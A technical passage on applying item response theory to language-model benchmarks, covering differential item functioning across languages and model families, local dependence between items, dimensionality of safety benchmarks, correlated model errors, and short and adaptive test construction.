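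### Measurement invariance and differential item functioning

Comparisons between groups of models depend on *measurement invariance*. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use a 1993 definition, which requires that test-takers with the same latent score have the same chance of giving each reply, whatever their group. An item that violates this has differential item functioning (DIF).

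An item shows DIF only if the groups' pass rates differ among models with the same latent score. Without that comparison, a difference in pass rates may just mean that one group is stronger.

DIF can affect an item's difficulty, its slope or both. A change in difficulty makes the item harder for one group at every latent score. A change in slope is easier to miss because both groups can still have the same average pass rate. Suppose the two columns in the table above describe one item in two groups of models. At −1, the item is easier for the group with the flat curve, and at +1 it is easier for the other group. If each group has as many models at −1 as at +1, both groups pass the item 50% of the time.

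A DIF check can only find items that change relative to other items. It misses a shift in difficulty shared by every item, as when a whole set of anchors leaks. It also misses a shared change in slope, because if every slope halves for one group, the replies look like those of a group whose models are half as spread out in ability.

### Translated items

Translation makes a good test of stability because the same models can take both versions. The language study fitted the IRT models separately in each language and compared the results. These are the average rank correlations between pairs of languages:

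| Item property | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty (2PL) | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Guessing rate (3PL) | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Discrimination (2PL) | 0.10 | about 0.10 |

Difficulty was the most stable property across languages, and discrimination was the least stable. Discrimination estimates from two separate halves of the models agreed much better within one language (0.61) than estimates from the full set did between languages (0.10), so estimation error doesn't explain the low agreement between languages.

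The study mainly reports agreement between languages as Kendall's W, which was 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination on MGSM. W is 1 when the rankings are identical, and it averages one divided by the number of rankings when they are unrelated. With 11 languages that average is 0.09, so the W for discrimination is only 0.10 above chance.

This also affects one of the study's robustness checks. The researchers removed the Indo-European languages to see whether their similarity had inflated the agreement on difficulty. They concluded that it had not, because W rose slightly on MGSM, from 0.54 to 0.56. But W tends to be higher with fewer languages, and only five remained. Measured as an average correlation, the agreement fell from 0.50 to 0.45 on MGSM and from 0.52 to 0.41 on Global MMLU. The similarity between these languages therefore seems to account for some of the agreement.

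The researchers then tested individual items for DIF against the English versions. As anchors they used the quarter of the items whose difficulty ranks varied least between languages. This left 187 items to test on MGSM, and on average 48% of them had shifted significantly in difficulty, compared with 32% of the tested items on Global MMLU. Swahili had the highest rate on Global MMLU, at 69%, and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM, at 63%. Because the anchors were the most stable items, these percentages overstate the share of shifted items in the whole pool. If none of the anchors shifted, about 36% of all the MGSM items did.

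Some of this apparent DIF may come from unequal slopes, because the check used Rasch difficulties. Suppose every model's latent score is 1 logit lower in Swahili than in English. The log-odds of passing fall by 1 on an item with a slope of 1, and by 2 on an item with a slope of 2. In a Rasch analysis, the steeper item would appear to have become 1 logit harder, although neither its difficulty nor its slope had changed. The problem is worst for languages in which the models do much worse than in English. The researchers did not test for DIF in discrimination because they had no set of items with stable slopes to use as anchors.

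The order of difficulty was more consistent for science and medicine than for other subjects, with average correlations of 0.59 and 0.49 under the Rasch model, and the researchers recommend treating STEM questions as more stable. But STEM questions also had the highest rate of DIF, at 45%, compared with 24% for the humanities. This may be because STEM questions differ more in difficulty, so their difficulties can shift further without changing their order. An evaluator who needs exact difficulties shouldn't assume that STEM items are safe to reuse across languages.

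### Model families and near ties

Shifts in opposite directions largely cancel out over a long test. The MGSM items moved by an average of 1.14 logits. If those shifts were random in direction, they would change the average difficulty of 187 items by only about 0.1 logits. A change that small matters little when two models are far apart, but it can decide which of two nearly equal models ranks first.

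In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) studied this with the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi model families. They first predicted each model's replies using between 8 and 128 latent dimensions, so that a family's general strength in mathematics, for example, would not count as DIF. They then estimated how much each family's log-odds on each item differed from the prediction.

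Next they kept the half of the items with the smallest differences between families. They selected items separately within groups with the same subject and similar difficulty, and weighted the items so that each group counted as much as before. To avoid testing models on items chosen with their own replies, they split the accounts that had uploaded the models in half. They used one half to select items and the other to score models, and then swapped the two.

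The overall rankings hardly changed. Only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs of models from different families switched order. Pairs within one percentage point of each other on the full benchmark switched much more often. The table compares the low-DIF items with random selections of the same length and composition:

| Benchmark | Near ties reversed on low-DIF items | Near ties reversed on random items |
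|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

If the order on the low-DIF items were unrelated to the original order, half of the pairs would switch. On MMLU-Pro, a lead of less than one point is therefore almost no help in predicting which model would lead on the low-DIF items. WinoGrande showed no effect beyond that of shortening the test.

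Part of the effect is not specific to families. On the four benchmarks with an effect, near ties between models of the same family also reversed about 10 percentage points more often than on random items. The excess for models of different families was 6.7 to 18.0 points larger. Differences in discrimination don't explain the result, because an excess of 14.2 to 24.0 points remained when Zheng and Yang matched the random items on a measure of discrimination.

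The low-DIF items are not necessarily a better test. A remaining difference between families might reflect a real ability that the latent dimensions missed. No family benefited consistently across benchmarks. Zheng and Yang also assigned models to families by name, which mixes the effects of the original model with those of later training by other people. Even so, it is sensible to treat a gap of less than one point between models from different families as a tie, unless the order holds on other selections of items.

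*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* examined discrimination on 1,000 MMLU-Pro items, measured as the correlation between a model's result on an item and its total on the others. Estimates from 72 models had an average correlation of 0.97 with estimates from random samples of 72 drawn from a larger pool of 122. When the researchers removed each of the 17 developers' models in turn, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.997 with those from the full pool.

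As in the earlier stability tests, the compared groups share many of their models, which raises these figures. The check shows that no single developer determines the estimates, but testing whether slopes estimated on some developers' models suit other developers' models would require two groups with no developer in common.

### Tests built for people

Sühr and colleagues argue that tests designed for people do not measure the same thing in AI models. They compare using these tests on models to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number even though the arm has no pulse. The developers of a personality test choose its items, estimate how strongly each one reflects a trait and check what the scores predict, all for a particular human population. This work does not show how the items behave in language models.

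Similar average scores are poor evidence of a similar personality. In one reference sample, human averages for the Big Five traits range from 2.89 to 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. Personality tests also include reversed items, on which agreement counts against the trait. A model that answers 4 to everything scores 4 on the ordinary items and 2 on the reversed ones. If there are equal numbers of each, its average is 3, which is within the range of the human averages.

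A better comparison uses each item's loading, which is how strongly the item is related to the trait and plays much the same role as discrimination. Sühr and colleagues give the example of an item about being inventive, which is meant to measure open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, its loading was 0.60, so the trait explained 36% of the variation in answers (0.60²). In 100 runs of a 2023 version of GPT-4, its loading was 0.25, so the trait explained about 6%.

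This experiment is weaker than the argument it illustrates. Differences between 100 runs of one model come from random sampling, much as if the researchers had tested one person 100 times. We have little reason to expect those differences to reflect a personality trait, even if the item works well for comparing one model with another. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable. A stronger test would compare loadings in people with loadings across many models.

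They are still right that anyone who applies human item properties to models has to show that those properties carry over, including anyone who places models on a scale calibrated on students or online workers. An evaluator can avoid unsuitable item properties by recalibrating the same questions on models. But the old name may not fit the new scale, since models may differ on "open-mindedness" items because of something other than open-mindedness.

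Sühr and colleagues add that we can't assume invariance between models either. By their count, MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so training a model on law could raise its average substantially without making it more intelligent. In this report's terms, the law items would become easier for that model than we would predict from its latent score on the other items.

### Running a DIF check

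The following procedure compares older models with newer ones, but it works for any two groups:

1. Choose the groups before looking at the results, and run both under the same conditions with the same scoring method.
2. Calibrate the items separately in each group.
3. Choose anchors and use them to put the two calibrations on one scale.
4. For each item, divide the remaining difference in difficulty by its standard error.
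5. Flag the items with differences too large to be chance, allowing for the number of tests.
6. Remove flagged items from the anchors, link the scales again and repeat until the list of flagged items stops changing.
7. Check whether the slopes have changed, and read the flagged items.

Suppose an item has a difficulty of 0.50 among the older models and −1.20 among the newer ones. Under the Rasch model, each calibration sets its own models' average score to 0, and the anchors come out 0.40 lower on average in the newer group. Adding 0.40 to the item's new difficulty puts it at −0.80 on the older models' scale, so the item has become 1.30 logits easier relative to the anchors. If the two standard errors are 0.25 and 0.30, the standard error of the difference is √(0.25² + 0.30²), or 0.39. The shift is 3.3 times that standard error, and a shift that large would occur by chance less than once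 in a thousand tests.

With 200 items, testing each at the usual 5% level would flag about ten by chance. The language study used the Benjamini–Hochberg method to limit these false flags. The evaluator sorts the items by p-value, from smallest to largest, and compares the k-th p-value with a threshold of 0.05 × k/200. The evaluator then flags every item up to the last one whose p-value is below its threshold. The item in the example has a p-value of about 0.0009. If that is the tenth smallest, its threshold is 0.0025, and the evaluator flags it.

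To test for a change in slope, the evaluator can fit this equation to the replies to one item, with g = 0 for older models and g = 1 for newer ones:

log-odds of passing = c₀ + c₁θ + c₂g + c₃θg

The coefficient c₂ is the gap between the groups at θ = 0, and c₃ is the change in slope. If the slope falls from 2 to 0.5 while the difficulty stays at 0, then c₂ = 0 and c₃ = −1.5. The latent scores should come from the anchors.

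Small changes in slope are hard to detect. Even for an item of average difficulty, with 100 models in each group, a slope of 1 would have to change by about 0.7 to be distinguishable from chance. Estimating one average change for a whole set of similar items, such as all the law questions, is more sensitive.

It also helps to run the whole check on two random halves of a single group, where it should flag few items. If it flags many, the standard errors are probably too small, perhaps because the group includes several versions of the same base model.

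### Leaked items, new training methods and drift

Suppose an item has a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 1, and half of the newer models have memorised the answer. Those models always pass, while the others pass as often as before:

| Latent score | Pass rate before the leak | Pass rate after the leak |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 12% | 56% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 88% | 94% |

The leak helps weak models most, so the item becomes easier and discriminates less. Between abilities of −1 and 3, the log-odds of a correct answer now rise by an average of about 0.63 per unit instead of 1. If only the strongest models had memorised the answer, the item could discriminate more instead.

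A new training method is more likely to affect many related items at once. If developers start training models to check their arithmetic, every item that depends on careful calculation, including items written later, becomes easier relative to the reading items. The slopes of the arithmetic items will fall if nearly all the new models pass those items, but rise if only the stronger models benefit from the training.

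The pattern of flagged items therefore suggests a cause, and a further test can help confirm it:

| Cause | Items likely to shift | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| Leak | Scattered items, or all items from one published source | Write new items of the same kind; they should not show the shift |
| New training method | Items from several sources that need the same skill | Write new items of the same kind; they should show it too |
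| Translation error | Individual items in one language | Correct the translation and run the item again |
| Stricter or more lenient judge | Items that need a judge model | Score the old replies with the new judge |

The older models should attempt the new items too, as when checking anchors. The test can still miss some leaks, because a model that trained on a leaked item may have learned to solve similar ones.

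*Drift* is psychometricians' term for a gradual change in an item's properties relative to other items. Rising pass rates alone don't establish drift, because newer models, if they are stronger, will pass more items even when every difficulty and slope stays the same. Evaluators therefore need to repeat the DIF check as new models arrive and record which models each calibration used.

When a whole category of items has drifted, separate scores for each category are usually better than a single score. If newer models have gained 2 logits in mathematics and nothing in reading, a single score will rise by between 0 and 2 logits, depending on how many items of each kind the pool contains.

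## Checking that items are independent of one another

*Local independence* is the assumption that, once an evaluator knows a model's overall latent score, its results on some items don't help predict its results on others. A model trained to check its arithmetic breaks this assumption because it passes more arithmetic items than its score predicts, so seeing it pass a few of them is a reason to expect more passes on the rest.

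The likelihood calculation multiplies the probabilities of separate replies, which is valid only if the items are independent. If a model has an even chance of passing each of two items, it has a 25% chance of passing both when they are independent. If the second item is a reworded copy of the first, the chance is closer to 50%, and passing the second item adds almost no evidence.

Local independence often fails because items share a passage or a template. A model that misreads a contract will probably get most of the questions about that contract wrong. Local independence also fails when some items draw on a second trait. If half the reading questions include tables, models that are good with tables will do better on that half than their latent scores predict.

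Items can also share a scoring quirk. If a scorer finds refusals by searching for set phrases and its list omits "I'd rather not", a model that usually refuses in those words will fail many items, even though the requests have nothing in common.

### What dependence costs

Dependence between items makes a pass rate less precise than it looks. If n items come in groups of m, and replies within a group have a correlation of r, they carry as much information as this number of independent items:

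effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

For 1,000 items in groups of 20 with a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the effective number is about 208. At a pass rate of 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/1,000), or 1.6 percentage points, if the items are independent. With 208 effective items it is √(0.25/208), or 3.5 points. The loss depends on both the size of the groups and the correlation:

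| How 1,000 items are grouped | Correlation within groups | Effective number | Standard error at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No groups | 0 | 1,000 | 1.6 points |
| Groups of 5 | 0.2 | 556 | 2.1 points |
| Groups of 20 | 0.05 | 513 | 2.2 points |
| Groups of 20 | 0.2 | 208 | 3.5 points |
| Groups of 100 | 0.2 | 48 | 7.2 points |

Writing more questions about the same passages hardly helps. Doubling each group from 20 questions to 40 raises the effective number of independent questions only from 208 to 227, while adding another 50 groups of 20 doubles it.

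Under the 2PL, dependence can also distort the scale. An item's discrimination reflects how closely it follows the latent score, and the fit estimates that score from the same items. If a large cluster of items are correlated for a reason unrelated to what the pool is meant to measure, the fit can pull the latent score towards whatever they share. The cluster's items then get high discriminations and look like the best items in the pool.

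### Measuring what is left over after the fit

The most common check is Q3, which the psychometrician Wendy Yen published in 1984. The evaluator fits the IRT model and subtracts each predicted chance of passing from the actual result, scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, to get a residual. If an AI model had a predicted 70% chance of passing an item and passed it, the residual is 0.3. Q3 for a pair of items is the correlation between their residuals across all the AI models.

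For two items that every model has a 50% chance of passing, a Q3 of 0.2 means that models get the same result on both 60% of the time, instead of the 50% expected if the items were independent. Evaluators often treat pairs with a Q3 above 0.2 or 0.3 as dependent. Each model's latent score is estimated from the same replies it is used to predict, so the differences between the model's actual and predicted results nearly cancel out across items. This pushes the average Q3 slightly below zero. Adjusted Q3 corrects for this by subtracting the average from each pair's Q3.

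Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, reported Q3 for the five benchmarks behind ATLAS, their adaptive testing system. They calibrated each benchmark on 3,467 to 4,680 models. The last column multiplies the share of dependent pairs by the number of other items in the benchmark:

| Benchmark | Items | Mean Q3 | Pairs with adjusted Q3 above 0.20 | Such partners per item, on average |
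|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 5,600 | 0.004 | 1.0% | 56 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,306 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 3 |
| TruthfulQA | 627 | 0.011 | 2.1% | 13 |
| ARC (school science) | 839 | 0.011 | 1.1% | 9 |
| WinoGrande | 1,045 | 0.007 | 0.8% | 8 |

Li and colleagues conclude that local independence holds reasonably well and that the few dependent pairs probably share a template or topic. The GSM8K figures support this, but the HellaSwag figures are harder to interpret because a pool with serious clustering can produce the same summary.

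The pool of 1,000 items in groups of 20 has 499,500 pairs, of which only 9,500 are within a group. If the pairs within groups have a correlation of 0.2 and the rest have none, the mean correlation is 0.0038. About half of the 9,500 within-group estimates would exceed 0.20, which is about 1% of all pairs. To rounding, both figures would match HellaSwag's, even though this pool would have lost four-fifths of its information.

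A small mean correlation also matters more in a larger pool, because the divisor in the formula is 1 plus the product of the mean correlation and the number of other items. A true mean of 0.004 across 5,600 items would give a divisor of about 23. HellaSwag's actual loss may be much smaller, because errors in the fitted curves can also leave a small positive correlation. To find out, an evaluator could link every pair of items with a correlation above 0.20 and check whether the links form clusters.

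Positive and negative correlations can also cancel out in the mean. In a pool of two equal clusters, with correlations of 0.3 within clusters and −0.3 between them, the mean is almost exactly zero. Correlations would probably cancel out this way in the bAbI deduction puzzles. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* found that these items grouped by answer word, using factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying scores that can reproduce the pattern of passes. A model that favours "wolf" does better than predicted on puzzles with that answer and worse on those where the answer is "sheep".

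Estimating Q3 for a single pair of items also requires many models. With 100 models, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.1, so chance alone puts about 2% of independent pairs above 0.20. In a pool of 5,000 items, that is more than 280,000 false alarms. An evaluator with few models should average Q3 over all the pairs in a suspected group and compare the result with the average for pairs from different groups.

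### Clusters that follow the right answer

Evaluators don't always know which groups to suspect. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, used a method that finds them from the replies. It places every model and every item on a two-dimensional map and adds the distance between them, d, to the Rasch formula:

log-odds of passing = θ − b − d

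A model is more likely to pass items near it on the map than expected from its latent score and the items' difficulty. Items end up close together if the same models do unexpectedly well on them.

The researchers fitted this to 1,348 models and 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of reasoning tasks. For each item, they counted how many of its ten nearest neighbours from the same task had the same right answer. They rescaled the result so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 means all ten matched. The score was 0.96 for yes/no items, 0.89 for true/false items and 0.37 for items with lettered options.

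In one of the tasks, Web of Lies, a model has to say whether a person is telling the truth. BgGPT passed all 122 items with the answer "yes" and none of the 128 with the answer "no", while Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. Each model was presumably giving the same answer every time, although their pass rates of 49% and 51% look like two similar, mediocre results.

Part of the clustering comes from the scoring method. In a separate experiment, Luo and colleagues gave 18 open models identical prompts with labelled options. They took each model's answer to be the option with the highest probability, based on either its label, such as "(B)", or its full text. Clustering by right answer was 0.06 to 0.09 higher when they scored labels, depending on whether they included the weakest model. A bias toward certain letters doesn't seem to be the main reason. When the researchers reassigned the labels without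 moving the options, models kept the same option 57% of the time and the same label 19%.

They then gave each model an extra term for each correct answer, so that a model could be better at items whose answer is "yes" than at items whose answer is "no". This reduced the clustering of yes/no items from 0.96 to 0.37, and to 0.11 when the terms could also differ by task. Removing the estimated contribution of these terms from the scores changed many ranks. A Phi model and a DeepSeek model had passed nearly the same number of items (3,253 and 3,239), but the Phi model fell from 396th to 814th place and the DeepSeek model rose from 344th to 97th.

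These changes depend heavily on the researchers' convention of making each model's terms average zero over the 41 different answers rather than over the items. Seventeen of those answers are numbers from a single counting task, which has only 250 of the 5,761 items. If the terms averaged zero over the items instead, their total contribution would be zero for every model, and removing it would change no ranks. The new ranking therefore partly reflects the decision to give a rare answer as much weight as a common one.

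Removing label effects doesn't necessarily make a ranking fairer. In the experiment with identical prompts, rankings of 17 models from label scoring had a correlation of 0.98 with rankings from scoring plain text without labels. After the researchers estimated and removed the label effects, the correlation fell to 0.88. If the labels cause the problem, scoring the text directly is better than adjusting for them afterwards.

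### Several traits in one pool

When a benchmark draws on a different trait from the rest of the pool, its items depend on one another. Psychometricians call the number of traits needed to explain the replies the pool's *dimensionality*.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a latent score for 134 models on each of their eight safety benchmarks and then ran a factor analysis on the scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. A single safety score would therefore leave more than half of the variance unexplained.

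The three factors were named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Over-refusal and refusal load in opposite directions on refusal strictness, as the negative correlations between OR-Bench-Hard and the refusal benchmarks suggest. Refusal strictness is almost uncorrelated with truthfulness (0.01) but has a correlation of 0.65 with contextual harm.

The researchers firmly conclude only that there are "at least two" traits, because their criteria disagreed about the third. They also fitted statistical models with one to four traits directly to the individual items and tested them on AI models left out of the fit. Adding a second trait raised the log-likelihood of the new replies by 14,718, a third by 6,794 and a fourth by 2,286. BIC, which penalises extra parameters, favoured two traits.

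The names of the factors are also uncertain, because the factors match the methods used to score the replies:

| Factor | Benchmarks | How the replies were scored |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | Language models as judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Smaller trained scoring models |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | String matching |

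AdvBench contains openly harmful requests, so one would expect it to group with HarmBench. It may have grouped with a health benchmark instead because its replies were scored by string matching, which would make the third factor at least partly a result of the scoring method. Rescoring the AdvBench replies with a judge model would test this. If AdvBench then moved to the refusal factor, "contextual harm" would be a poor name for what the two benchmarks had in common. The opposition between refusal and over-refusal doesn't have this problem, because judge models scored both sides.

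Capability benchmarks are often divided into subjects, but the subjects may not measure separate traits. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 expert-level questions in eight subject areas. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, analysed 29 models' answers to 428 of these questions. Subject labels explained 3.5% of the variance in the main patterns of passes and failures, which was not statistically significant. In simulated data with only one ability, the labels explained 3.1% on average by chance, and the threshold for significance was 4.2%.

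Correlations between residuals were also almost the same within subjects (−0.462) as between them (−0.466). Both are far below zero because the method subtracts one quantity from another on a different scale, so only the difference between the two correlations is informative.

Because a null result from 29 models could mean that the test was too weak, Sharma and colleagues simulated models with separate abilities for different groups of subjects. The test of subject labels detected these separate abilities in 79% of simulations when their correlation was 0.8, but in only about a third when it was 0.9. Clearly distinct subject abilities are therefore unlikely, but slightly different ones remain possible.

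Another of their tests did find differences between subjects. The median correlation between the models' rankings in two subjects was 0.43, but it should be about 0.68 if a single ability determines performance in every subject. Fewer than 1% of the simulations with one ability had a median that low. This may be because most of the models have similar abilities and a few are far from the rest, while the simulated abilities followed a normal distribution. Models with similar abilities easily change rank, even when only one ability is involved. Simulating from the models' estimated scores would show whether this accounts for the gap.

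The study tested only whether dependence follows subject labels, so it would miss factors that cut across subjects. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* found such factors in MMLU-Pro. The four main ones seemed to separate kinds of thinking, such as multi-step calculation, recall and applied judgement, and questions from the same subject could differ widely on them. GPT-5 suggested names for the factors after reading the 100 questions most strongly related to each, and the researchers revised them, so the names are best treated as descriptions. Still, both studies suggest that dividing a pool by subject is a poor way to find its separate traits.

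### Models that share data and ancestry

IRT also assumes that models reply independently of one another once their latent scores and the item's properties are known. But many models share training data, and some are adapted from the same base model.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. It covered 349 models from a Hugging Face dataset and 71 from HELM. Agreement was higher between models with the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size. Two related Llama models in the HELM data chose the same answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models also agreed more, so replacing weak models with stronger ones may make errors more correlated.

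In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind estimated the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes the researchers already knew. The models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Some of this correlation is unavoidable and is not evidence of shared thinking. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have errors with a correlation of 1, even if they had learned from completely different sources. The models had also probably seen some of the outcomes in training.

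Both measures include the effect of the questions themselves. Most forecasters are wrong about an unexpected event, and most models choose a tempting wrong option. An IRT model already accounts for differences in difficulty, so the relevant figure for calibration is the correlation across items between two models' residuals, which are what remains of their results after the fit removes the effects of difficulty and latent score.

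Sampling each reply separately does not remove this dependence. *Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (Khalaf, Vithana and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes replies to one prompt from errors across many prompts. On a given prompt, two models' random choices are independent. But two related models may both have a 90% chance of passing one prompt and a 20% chance of passing another of the same estimated difficulty, so their results are still correlated across prompts.

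The formula for the effective number of items also applies to models. Suppose 100 models come from ten families of ten, and residuals within a family have a correlation of 0.3. The divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 100 models provide about as much information as 27 independent ones. The smallest possible standard error of an item's difficulty rises from 0.20 to 0.38 logits. Adding items doesn't reduce it, because each item's difficulty is still estimated from the same 27 effective models.

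Large model families also pull the estimates towards their own strengths and weaknesses. If 60 of the 100 models descend from one base model that is bad at geometry, geometry items will look harder than they are for other models. Comparing two random halves of the models will not reveal this, because both halves will contain members of that family.

When models are divided into calibration and test sets, it is better to keep whole families together. For ARC, Li and colleagues calibrated the items on 3,296 models and tested them on 321 models from the Mixtral family. The average error in the estimated latent scores was 0.091, compared with 0.084 for a random split. This check is easy to pass because it compares scores from a short test with scores from the full benchmark, and both seem to use the same item properties. Errors in predicted pass rates are more informative because actual pass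 rates don't depend on the calibration. These errors rose from 3.2 percentage points for the random split to 4.4 for the Mixtral split, so the calibration carried over fairly well, with some loss.

Evaluators can also reduce the dependence by including fewer closely related models, as Land and Bikel did when they excluded models that passed very similar sets of items. To get realistic margins of error for item difficulties, evaluators can repeat the calibration many times, each time on a random selection of whole model families.

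### Grouped standard errors, grouped items and separate scales

When the groups are known, the simplest remedy is to calculate the standard error from group totals instead of individual items. Suppose a model answers five questions on each of four passages and passes 5, 4, 1 and 0 of them. Its pass rate is 50%, so the expected total for each passage is 2.5. The actual totals differ from this by 2.5, 1.5, −1.5 and −2.5, and the squares of these differences add up to 17. Dividing √17 by the 20 questions gives a standard error of 21 percentage points, compared with 11 if the questions are treated as independent. In practice, the estimate needs dozens of groups.

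This standard error also includes differences in difficulty between the passages. That is appropriate for estimating how the model would do on new passages, but it exaggerates the uncertainty when comparing models on the same ones. If a second model passes 4, 3, 0 and 0 questions, the first leads by 1, 1, 1 and 0, an average of 0.75 per passage. The same calculation on these differences gives a lead of 15 points with a standard error of about 4.

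For a latent score, the evaluator can add up a(x − P) within each group, square each total, sum the squares, take the square root and divide by the test information. The IRT formula already accounts for difficulty, so the result reflects only the dependence that remains. If the items are independent, the result should be close to the usual standard error.

Grouped standard errors correct the margins but leave the item properties as they were. A grouped-item model, which psychometricians call a testlet model, corrects both by adding a term for how well each model does on each group:

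log-odds of passing = a(θ − b + g)

Here g is positive if the model does better on this group than its latent score predicts, and it averages zero across models. For items with a slope of 1 at the model's level, a within-group correlation of 0.2 corresponds to a standard deviation in g of roughly 1.1 logits. The terms for each right answer in the BBH study have a similar form. With 50 groups and 100 models there are 5,000 values of g, so the evaluator usually assumes they follow a normal distribution and estimates its spread. A simpler option is to treat each passage as one item and record the share of its questions that the model passed. This removes the dependence within passages but loses the differences between their questions.

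A group term treats the extra trait as a nuisance. A trait that matters in its own right, such as over-refusal, should have its own scale. The evaluator can fit one scale and then several to the replies of some models, and keep the extra scales if adding them improves predictions of other models' replies. Recalculating Q3 afterwards shows whether the clusters have gone.

Each separate scale has fewer items, so its scores are less precise. The HLE subset has only 18 engineering questions, and a Rasch score from 18 items has a standard error of at least 0.47 logits. Fitting the scales together can recover some precision when the traits are related. In the safety study, a model's replies on contextual harm would help estimate its refusal strictness, because the two correlate at 0.65, but its replies on truthfulness would add almost nothing.

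## Choosing fewer prompts without losing accuracy

A dozen well-chosen prompts can measure a model as precisely as a hundred badly chosen ones, so an evaluator can often use a much shorter test. But the savings are less dependable than the headline figures would lead one to expect, and for some purposes a random sample of prompts works just as well.

### Why some items are more informative

The information an item provides, a²P(1 − P), comes from two quantities. One is the slope of the item's curve, aP(1 − P), which is how fast the chance of passing changes with the latent score. The other is the variance of the reply, P(1 − P), which is how much the result varies by chance. A difference in latent score is easier to detect when the slope is large and the variance is small. Dividing the squared slope by the variance gives what statisticians call Fisher information:

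information = [aP(1 − P)]² / [P(1 − P)] = a²P(1 − P)

Since the standard error is one divided by the square root of the total information, a standard error of 0.3 takes 1/0.3², or 11.1, units:

| Distance between model and item | Information, a = 1 | Items needed | Information, a = 2 | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 logits | 0.25 | 45 | 1.00 | 12 |
| 1 logit | 0.197 | 57 | 0.420 | 27 |
| 2 logits | 0.105 | 106 | 0.071 | 158 |

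Twelve items with a = 2 at the model's own level measure it about as precisely as 106 items with a = 1 that are two logits away. But steep items become less informative quickly as their difficulty moves away from the model's level. At two logits, an item with a = 2 is less informative than one with a = 1. A short test made of steep items is therefore precise only for models near those items' difficulties.

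### Building a short fixed test

A fixed short test gives every model the same items, so the items have to suit a range of models. Spagliardi and colleagues built such tests with a method they call Marginal Fisher Information:

1. Calibrate all the items on a set of training models and estimate each model's latent score.
2. Start with an empty test.
3. For each unused item, calculate how much adding it would reduce the sum of the training models' standard errors.
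4. Add the item with the largest reduction.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the test has the planned length.

New models then answer these items, and the evaluator estimates their latent scores with the item properties held fixed.

A simpler method ranks the prompts by their total information over all the training models and takes the top of the list, but it can do worse than random selection. When each method chose 51 of the 1,000 Anthropic red-team prompts, the correlation between new models' order on those prompts and their order on the full benchmark was 0.68 for the simpler method, 0.78 for random selection and 0.87 for the stepwise method. The simpler method probably does worse because it keeps picking prompts for the part of the scale where models are most concentrated, while the stepwise method gives such prompts less value once the test already measures those models well.

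The best-known fixed tests are tinyBenchmarks (Maia Polo et al., 2024) and metabench (Kipnis et al., 2025). Both reduce collections of capability benchmarks to 1–3% of their items. According to Krumdick et al., tinyBenchmarks groups items that the same models tend to pass, or that have similar IRT properties, and keeps an item near the centre of each group. Metabench selects items by Fisher information.

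The pass rate on chosen items is a poor estimate of the pass rate on the whole benchmark, because the chosen items may be harder or easier than the rest. The tinyBenchmarks method corrects for this by combining the observed replies with predictions for the remaining items. With k chosen items out of N:

estimated pass rate = (k/N) × observed pass rate + (1 − k/N) × average predicted chance on the other items

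Suppose a model passes 60% of 50 items chosen from a benchmark of 1,000, and its latent score predicts an average pass rate of 72% on the other 950. Its estimated accuracy on the full benchmark is 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 72%, or 71.4%. The IRT predictions have 95% of the weight, so errors in the IRT fit carry over to the estimate.

### Choosing items during the test

An adaptive test picks each item using the model's earlier replies, so it can give easy items to weak models and hard ones to strong models. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, developed one version. ATLAS, the system by Li and colleagues, follows the same loop with different rules:

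| Step | Fluid Benchmarking | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | Centre of the prior | 0, with the first item as close to that difficulty as possible |
| Selection | The most informative unused item | A random choice from the five most informative unused items |
| Update | The most probable latent score, given the replies and the prior | The average of the plausible scores, weighted by their probability |
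| Stopping rule | A fixed number of items | A target standard error, with at least 30 and at most 500 items |

Suppose an adaptive test uses a standard normal prior, the update rule of Fluid Benchmarking and items that all have a = 2. The model's ability estimate starts at 0. The model passes an item of difficulty 0, which raises the estimate to 0.52. It then fails an item of difficulty 0.5, and the estimate falls to 0.16. It passes an item of difficulty 0.2, and the estimate rises to 0.43. These changes tend to shrink as the model answers more items, and the difficulty of the items settles near the model's ability. By then the model passes about half of them, whatever its ability, so the pass rate on an adaptive test gives very little information about ability.

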